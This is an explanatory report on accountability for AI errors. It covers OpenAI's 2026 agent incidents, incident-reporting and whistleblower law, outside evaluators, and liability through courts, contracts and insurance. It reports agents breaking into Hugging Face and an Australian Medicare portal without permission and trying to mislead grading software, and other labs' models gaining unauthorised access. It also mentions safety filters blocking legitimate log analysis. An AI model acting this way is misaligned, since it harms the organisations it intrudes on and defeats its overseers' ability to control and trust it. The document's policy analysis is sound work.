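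The test also does not check whether news of a problem reaches the named person. OpenAI could have named somebody for every decision in 2026 and still failed as it did, because the staff who saw the first signs were not the people who could act on them.

Three of the paper's authors disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends. They do not claim that theory shows their measures will work.

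### Who knew about OpenAI's agents

The timeline below draws on OpenAI's August technical report, on Australian government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and on Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission during training | An internal OpenAI team |
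| 19 June, Australian time | An agent breaches a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance | Apparently nobody |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about a test. On-call staff advise that OpenAI need not stop it | On-call staff |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders take the affected system offline, rebuild it and let the tests resume | Security leaders, who do not know how significant the agents' messages are |
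| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in. OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face, and announces it the next day | Everyone |
| 11–12 August | OpenAI identifies and records the Medicare breach | OpenAI's security team |
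| 1 September | Altman meets Australia's deputy prime minister and does not mention the breach | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | The agency, once it reads the email the next day |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | The government |
| 24 September, Australian time | Australia announces the breach | Everyone |

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting in May and 20 July. The May team knew what it had seen, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the agents had been communicating on this scale, or why it mattered. A clinic is in much the same position when a doctor corrects a wrong medicine without reporting it. OpenAI has not settled on how much to blame itself. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in the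 summary published the same day that they "should" have.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. Responders took the affected system offline on 5 July, repaired the faults they knew about and let the tests resume two days later. The agents got into Hugging Face within the week. Whoever stops a system needs to understand what went wrong before allowing it to restart.

The test on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Since then, automated monitors have begun alerting researchers and security engineers, day and night for the most severe cases. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

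Hugging Face reported an attack on its systems to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was the source, according to SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026). The Record reported that Hugging Face also tried to analyse its records of the attack with leading AI models, and complained that the models' safety filters blocked the work. The two companies discovered the connection on 20 July by comparing what they knew, when OpenAI found stolen access credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. If Hugging Face had not detected the intrusion, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out whom its agents had attacked.

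### How Australia found out

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident. At the time, nobody in the Australian government knew that an OpenAI agent had breached the Medicare portal five weeks earlier.

The agent had been researching public medical spending in an internal test. It accessed non-public files, including aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the portal holds no individual claims or medical histories.

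The breach went unnoticed for 54 days. OpenAI then took 29 days to tell Australia, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It emailed a mailbox meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, first saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI safety institute heard nine days after the email arrived.

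OpenAI accounts for 83 of these 92 days, but the Australian government's own systems also missed the breach, and a government inquiry will look at why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice. He also said the agent might have affected three other government websites. It isn't public whether Altman knew of the breach when he met Marles on 1 September.

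### Looking through old records

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching records of past training and testing. After OpenAI's July disclosure, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organizations' systems.

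The four incidents amount to roughly one in 35,000 transcripts. The rate is low, but Anthropic already had the records of all four and did not recognize them until it went looking. The search could also have missed misbehaviour it was not designed to find.

Other companies have made similar disclosures. On 18 September Google acknowledged that Gemini had accessed three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May, Mynavi News reports, and Meta has also disclosed a break-in by one of its models. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to an October article in *Fortune*. A company that searches harder finds more incidents, so these counts, like error reports in hospitals, cannot be used to rank the companies by safety. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September brief from the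 Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of experts set up by the United Nations, states that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

### What companies must report

Someone could see those patterns if companies had to report incidents to a public authority. Three laws require this, or soon will.

| Law | What companies must report | To whom | How fast | From when |
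|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as a death, serious harm to health, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national authority where the incident happened | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
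| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Article 73 covers systems that a provider has put on the market, so it would not have applied to an internal research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face. It also depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, which the Digital Omnibus postponed. Article 55 matters more to the companies in this section. All four have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives them five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models and lets them add details later.

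Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the agents at Hugging Face hurt nobody. A category closer to what happened covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI found that some agents had tried to mislead the software that graded them, but found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. A lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report this. Outsiders cannot find out whether it did, because California keeps the reports confidential. From January 2027 the state is due to publish an anonymized summary each year.

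The Medicare breach would probably not count under SB 53 either. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to tell California rather than Australia. None of these laws requires a company to notify the organization its model broke into, although data breach laws sometimes do.

The deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so they could have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI took to tell Australia but not the 54 days before it noticed. SB 53 addresses part of this earlier period by requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months.

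### Staff who raise the alarm

Employees may know about a problem long before any authority does. SB 53 protects staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Employers may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief their directors every quarter.

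These protections don't cover an engineer who sees something alarming but has no safety role, though California's general whistleblower law may cover a report of illegal conduct. In Europe, anyone who works for an AI company can anonymously report a breach of the AI Act to the AI Office, and EU rules against retaliation have covered such reports since August 2026. In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a US federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but it has not become law.

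Companies' own contracts can also silence staff. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. It dropped these terms after they became public. Under its policy since 2024, Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety rules anonymously and promises not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

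Some employees resign to speak out. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, left Anthropic in September 2026 and said AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligent AI. Employees who stay have to trust the protections for people who speak out, but they can still see what the company does next, which those who resign cannot.

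Whistleblower rules would probably not have helped OpenAI in May, because there is no public evidence that the team that saw the agents' messages feared punishment. The team needed a rule about which observations to report and to whom.

### Outside evaluators and auditors

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to examine the Hugging Face incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They say the review covered 26 June to 13 July, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes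 the sighting in May. The review also concentrated on the agents rather than the managers, so the public account of why OpenAI's staff did not act sooner comes mostly from OpenAI.

Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR had made clear it was not investigating root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since urged companies to allow independent investigations that would establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months.

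In the autumn Anthropic and OpenAI both offered outside evaluators longer access. On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

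Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison with bank examiners makes oversight of AI companies look stronger than it is. A bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and finally freeze a product. In October they noted that, as far as they could see, no laboratory had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything. The terms announced since then provide for access and publication, but still not for the power to halt a model. They propose evaluators paid from a shared fund, with a contractual power to block a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability.

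Such a power would not be enough by itself. Rosenbacke and his co-authors describe how the Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. An evaluator who depends on an AI company for access and information might hesitate in the same way.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September, AI companies promised to accept more outside scrutiny. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Microsoft is not one of the six. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will be choosing auditors before they know what those auditors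 should check.

### Why companies keep incidents confidential

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of a break-in can help the next attacker, particularly before the maker of the affected software has fixed it. OpenAI told one maker about a flaw on 6 July, weeks before publishing anything. Details of how a company trains its models are valuable to competitors. An incident may also involve a third party that does not want publicity, and OpenAI's technical report leaves one affected service unnamed. An early account may be wrong, and lawyers can use it in court. SB 53 lets companies redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets and security, provided that they explain the redactions.

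Critics reply that companies can protect the details without hiding that something happened. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company record every important decision, publish a summary that gives a reason and a time limit for anything withheld, and let an independent supervisor see the full record. They concede that even a public list of who holds which powers shows outsiders where to apply pressure.

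Other critics object that the company decides what an investigator may see. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the LessWrong forum version of METR's report, accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. One of them wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested requiring this by law after sufficiently serious incidents.

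Most of the companies' reasons are arguments against publishing an incident, not against telling the victim in private. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, while its investigation was still early. Hugging Face already knew that somebody had attacked it. Australia did not know, so it needed the warning more, but it got no email for 29 days. OpenAI could have sent that email sooner, with a note that some facts were still unconfirmed.

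## How law, contracts and insurance divide the cost of an error

When an AI error costs somebody money, the loss usually falls first on the person who relied on the output, such as a customer, patient or applicant. It stays with them unless they get the deployer to pay. The deployer may then try to recover the money from the provider, and either company may have insurance. Each step takes time and legal fees, so small losses often stay with the person who relied on the output.

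### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that Air Canada did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November.

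According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an Air Canada representative admitted the following February that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt's report of the error had therefore reached someone who could act on it, but the airline still refused the refund.

Air Canada argued before British Columbia's small claims tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". News reports often attribute the separate-entity argument to Air Canada, but the wording is Rivers's.

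Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that Moffatt had suffered a loss as a result. Reasonable reliance was the hardest to show, because the correct rule was one click away. Rivers held that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

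Rivers awarded CA$812.02: $650.88 for the difference in fares, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The decision contains two $10 mistakes in adding up the fares, which made the damages $20 too low.

The ruling settles less than its fame suggests. Lerners' *It Was My Chatbot Not Me* points out that the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, and Business Law Today adds that it is not a court. Other judges do not have to follow the ruling. Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff without giving the tribunal a copy, so Rivers never had to decide whether a well-written contract could have protected the airline. The exchange took place before ChatGPT came out, and the airline did not say what kind of software the chatbot was, so commentators who call its answer an AI "hallucination" are guessing.

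### Later rulings

Courts have since considered larger claims, mostly against providers. In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The judge noted that the journalist had not believed the claim, that OpenAI warned users about errors, and that Walters had not shown any damage. Moffatt, by contrast, had believed the chatbot and could prove the exact amount of the loss.

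In the same month, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. A mother had sued over her teenage son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was a defective product.

*It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, predicts that US courts will reach the same result as the Canadian tribunal. American law treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, so a company cannot argue that its software acted on its own. Contracts that software makes can also bind the company even if no employee reviewed them.

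*AI Liability In Business Contracts* (Barnes Law, 2026) explains that under English law an AI system cannot owe a duty or be sued, so a customer has to claim against the businesses that supplied or used it. The outcome of a claim depends on what the customer was told, whether it was reasonable to rely on that, and what the business had promised.

### California's AB 316

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. For example, a delivery company whose routing software sends a lorry under a low bridge cannot defend itself by saying that the software chose the route.

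The company keeps its other defences. It can still argue that the driver ignored a height sign, that something else caused the crash, or that nobody could have foreseen the error. The last defence may achieve much of what the banned argument did, because a company that says it could not have predicted what its AI agent would do is making a similar point. But it then has to answer questions about what it knew and what it tested. AB 2575, the vetoed nurses' bill, would also have barred the argument that a worker's failure to override the output ended everyone else's responsibility.

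### Deloitte's refund

Business customers often settle who pays for an error without going to court. In 2025, under a contract worth about A$440,000, Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a report to the federal employment department on the system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

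Deloitte supplied a corrected version in October 2025, in which it disclosed that its staff had used the language model GPT-4o. The firm also refunded the final instalment of its fee. It did not say publicly whether the model had produced the errors. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

The department got a partial refund, and the amount may have little to do with the harm a bad report can do. If officials had relied on the invented quotation when they decided how to treat welfare recipients, the refund would not have compensated anyone who lost benefits. The department got the money back only because an outsider checked the footnotes.

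### The European Union's product liability rules

A new EU Product Liability Directive will make it easier for people in the EU to claim directly from a provider, because it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the provider was careless. A court can order the provider to disclose evidence and may presume that the product was defective if the provider refuses. When the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The provider remains liable for faults it introduces in later updates and cannot use a contract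 to escape this liability.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, except for property and data used only for work. It would help a patient who suffered a stroke because an AI-drafted note wrongly listed a blood thinner. It would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money, and it does not cover someone who misses out on a job or a loan. It makes manufacturers and sellers liable, not organizations that only use the software, so a claim against the patient's clinic would fall under national law.

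In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover many of the remaining cases. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have presumed in some cases that the fault had led to the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone in Moffatt's position therefore depends on each country's ordinary contract and negligence law.

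### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used hiring software from Workday, and got none. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination. Workday replied that US employment discrimination law applies to employers and that it only sold software.

In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, the legal term for someone who acts on another's behalf. She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed over part of their hiring process to Workday, because its tools screened and recommended candidates. According to Mondaq, a vendor whose software only stores résumés may have a much more limited role.

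In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. A ruling of 22 June 2026 let claims under California's discrimination law go ahead because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's race claim because the plaintiff had added it without permission, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

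On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of other applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the classes could include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. Workday argues that customers themselves switch on and configure three different features, and that no evidence shows its AI scored the people in the age group. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

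Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminated. Lin has ruled only that the plaintiffs may try to prove it, and that a vendor can in principle be liable as an employer's agent. If she accepts Workday's latest arguments, applicants may have to sue separately, and few could afford to.

Vendors also try to rule out agency in their contracts. Loyal Agents, a project that collects AI companies' terms, quotes OpenAI's business agreement, under which the company and its customer "are not legal partners or agents". Such a clause is unlikely to settle whether a vendor is an agent when a job applicant sues, because the applicant never signed the agreement. In Mobley, Lin looked at the work that employers had allegedly handed over to the vendor.

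### Claims over OpenAI's agents

Hugging Face was not using an OpenAI product when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and neither was the Australian agency responsible for the Medicare portal. Victims like these would have to rely on general law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets hacking victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but only if the defendant intended the unauthorized access. Intent is hard to prove when a company did not know what its agent was doing.

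The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would change the test for liability. A company that knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage. The developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack, and it failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers could face criminal as well as civil liability, and federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop them.

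The bill does not define who pays for AI errors other than hacking, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Both bills, like the Right to Override Act, will lapse in January unless Congress passes them.

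On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's existing rules on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments.

Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Foreseeability will probably be central to the case, since AB 316 lets defendants argue that nobody could have predicted the harm. OpenAI had seen its agents reach the internet without permission in May, which helps the state, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know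 how significant the May incident was.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

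In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California wants the court to order changes, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of these counted as one violation, the penalties for the two named defendants would come to about $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, and the orders and lost profits would hurt it far more. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled.

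Even if the state wins, the organizations that the agents attacked may get little of the money and would probably have to bring their own claims. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and Florida's attorney general has sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

### What provider contracts do with the loss

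A deployer that has paid a customer may want the provider to reimburse it. Whether it can recover the money depends mostly on its contract with the provider, especially on four kinds of clause.

Reworked, a publication about workplace technology, finds that every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims the accuracy of outputs, meaning that it does not promise they are correct. OpenAI supplies its services "as is", and Microsoft's terms make users responsible for how they use answers from its Copilot assistant. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, which cover schools, require customers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements "without independently checking their accuracy".

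That instruction suits text that somebody reads before using, but it is of little use with an AI agent, which may act before anyone can check. Anthropic's consumer terms warn that such actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended", as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms.

A **warranty** is a promise about the product, and the customer can sue if the supplier breaks it. Barnes Law advises suppliers not to promise that an AI system will be accurate or free of errors, but to promise things they can control, such as completing specified tests or meeting agreed security standards. A hospital could ask the supplier to warrant that it has tested the software on patients like the hospital's own. Without a promise of this kind, the supplier may not have broken the contract when the output is wrong, and the hospital would then have nothing to claim.

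A **liability cap** limits how much the provider owes if it breaks a promise. Reworked reports that the cap is typically the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. Providers usually also exclude consequential losses, which follow indirectly from the error, such as sales a company misses while it repairs the damage.

An **indemnity** is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. Vendors commonly promise to defend customers against claims that the product infringes a copyright or patent. Mondaq warns that this does not help a customer who faces a discrimination claim. Customers often promise to indemnify the vendor in return, sometimes in much broader terms.

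Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, appears to make customers cover claims that arise because they did not apply the required human oversight to its AI agents, according to PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk*. PromptArmor sells security reviews of vendors, so it has a reason to make their terms sound alarming. If its description is right, a customer whose reviewers approve everything unread may lose its own claim and also owe Splunk money.

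Some providers ask for a **release**, in which the customer gives up claims in advance. OpenAI's original terms for its new ChatGPT Business Hub seemed to cover disputes unrelated to the service, including claims over material that businesses had published before signing up. OpenAI changed the terms on 18 November, hours after a reporter contacted it, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*. The narrower release now covers claims arising from a business's own chatbot on the service, which is the kind of claim a business would have if the chatbot gave its customers wrong information.

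These clauses have legal limits. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other exclusions must be reasonable. In the US, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets people undo some mistakes they make with automated systems if the system gave them no chance to correct them. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) argues that customers can use this rule against providers of AI agents that buy things for them, and that providers cannot remove it by contract.

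### Meta's "solely responsible" clause

The AI terms that drew the most attention in 2026 were Meta's proposed new Commercial Terms for every business that uses Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. They warned that "AI features may make mistakes" and made customers "solely responsible" for the features and their results. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* objected that Meta, which builds and controls the model, can see much more of how it behaves than a customer can. The clause also covered changes made by features that Meta switches on automatically, although a spokesperson said advertisers could opt out of individual features.

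Meta's "solely responsible" terms are not in force. Meta planned to introduce them on 30 October, then on 20 November, and then paused them. Dickinson Wright still warned businesses on 9 November about a large provider's "solely responsible" terms, which match Meta's wording, but did not name the provider or mention a pause.

In *Our Approach to Updating Our Commercial Terms of Service* (2026), Meta attributes the pause to concerns from news publishers and others about its web crawlers, the programs that copy websites. It plans further consultation in early 2027. Meta does not mention the AI clause, so the clause could come back unchanged.

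Even with the update paused, Meta's Ad Creative Generative AI Terms, dated May 2024 and still in force, make advertisers "solely responsible" for judging whether AI-generated material is correct and fit to publish, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026). That duty begins when an advertiser uses or posts the material. The proposed clause would also have covered changes the advertiser did not choose. The licence for Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download, also puts the risk of "any output and results" on the user, according to ConductAtlas.

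Under Meta's separate Business AI Terms, which are not among the four documents that Meta paused, a shop that uses Meta's AI to answer customers on WhatsApp has to cover Meta's losses and legal fees from claims over what the AI writes. National Law Review gives the example of an AI agent that misstates a refund policy. The shop might have to compensate the customer, as Air Canada did, and pay for Meta's lawyers if the customer sued Meta too. A court might refuse to enforce part of this indemnity, but National Law Review advises businesses to assume that it will be enforced in full.

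### A capped claim

Mondaq describes a company that pays $100,000 a year for software to screen job applicants, under a contract that caps the vendor's liability at the last 12 months' fees. Suppose a faulty update by the vendor leads rejected applicants to sue the company for discrimination. The company settles for $600,000 and spends $250,000 on lawyers and $50,000 on reassessing old applications, for a total of $900,000.

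| Terms of the contract | Most the vendor owes | Left with the company |
|---|---|---|
| No promise about discrimination, and an indemnity for copyright and patent claims only | $0 | $900,000 |
| A promise to comply with discrimination law, with the standard cap | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| The same promise, with a separate cap of five times the annual fee | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| An uncapped indemnity for discrimination claims that the software causes | $850,000 | $50,000 |

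In the last case, the company still pays for reassessing the applications, because an indemnity for other people's claims does not normally cover the customer's own work. The vendor might also argue that this work was an excluded consequential loss under the other contracts. In the first case, the company could pay more than $900,000 if it had promised to indemnify the vendor and the applicants had sued both.

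Vendors have a serious argument for caps. If the same faulty update reached 300 customers with losses of this size, the total would be $270 million, nine times the $30 million those customers pay in annual fees. A vendor without caps might go bankrupt and leave most of the customers with little. It could also cover the risk by charging every customer more, including those that use the software only to schedule interviews. The usual compromise is to raise the cap for specified claims, as in the third row.

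Raising the cap helps only if the company can prove that the software was at fault. Mondaq recommends negotiating for access to test results and the vendor's cooperation in lawsuits. Barnes Law advises businesses to keep logs of prompts, outputs, software versions and human reviews. A company that cannot show which version rejected the applicants may recover nothing, even under an uncapped indemnity.

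### Insurers' AI exclusions

The screening company might have insurance against employment claims. If the policy had a $100,000 deductible, the insurer could pay $750,000 of the $850,000 the company spent on the settlement and lawyers. Many older policies do not mention AI, so whether they cover an AI error depends on their general wording.

Insurers have begun to remove this ambiguity, often in their own favour. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses for general business liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The clauses apply to software that creates content, such as a chatbot, so they may not exclude harm from an older program that only calculates a score. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader clause for some professional and management policies that excludes claims connected with almost any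 use of AI. If the screening company's policy had a clause like this, the company would have to pay the $750,000 itself.

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that point. Insurers fear thousands of simultaneous claims more than a single large one, because many businesses use the same few models and a fault in one could affect all the businesses that use it. Insurance relies on many customers paying for the few who suffer a loss in a given year, so it fails if they all suffer one in the same year.

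Insurers can also limit AI cover without excluding it. A broker told the *Financial Times* in May 2025 that a policy covering up to $5 million might pay only $25,000 for AI-related claims. That amount would barely cover the first weeks of a lawsuit.

### Policies that cover AI errors

Other insurers cover the errors that these exclusions leave out. In May 2025 the London insurance market Lloyd's began offering a policy through the startup Armilla. It covers court claims against a business when an underperforming AI product harms a customer or another third party, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has sold a related product that backs a provider's promise that its model will perform at a stated level. This can make the promise worth more to a customer who might otherwise doubt that a small provider could pay.

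Armilla assesses the AI system before insuring it, and the policy pays only if the system later does worse than expected. The *Financial Times* gave the example of a chatbot whose answers were right 95% of the time at first and only 85% later. A customer who received a wrong answer while the chatbot was still right 95% of the time might have a good claim against the business, but the business could not claim on this policy.

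A business that buys such a policy therefore needs to measure its error rate regularly, or it will not be able to show that the system got worse. It also needs to budget for the expected errors. If the chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year and is right 95% of the time, it gives 5,000 wrong answers. Most will cost nobody anything, but if 1% of them each lead to a loss the size of Moffatt's, the business will owe about $40,000 a year that the policy does not cover.

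## Who bears the cost inside the organization

When Air Canada paid Jake Moffatt CA$812.02, it had to decide whose budget to charge, perhaps customer service or the team that ran the chatbot. Any organization that pays for an AI error has to make this choice, even if nobody discusses it. An error can also leave employees with extra hours of checking, a lost bonus or a lost job.

Employers can seldom make employees repay a large loss. German courts, for example, do not hold employees liable for slight negligence, and they divide the loss between employer and employee when the negligence is ordinary. California generally bars employers from deducting the cost of honest mistakes from wages. Sub-postmasters had no such protection from Horizon's shortfalls, because their contracts made them liable. The penalties an organization can impose on employees, such as a warning, a bad appraisal or dismissal,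 mostly don't recover the money.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a person can take the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

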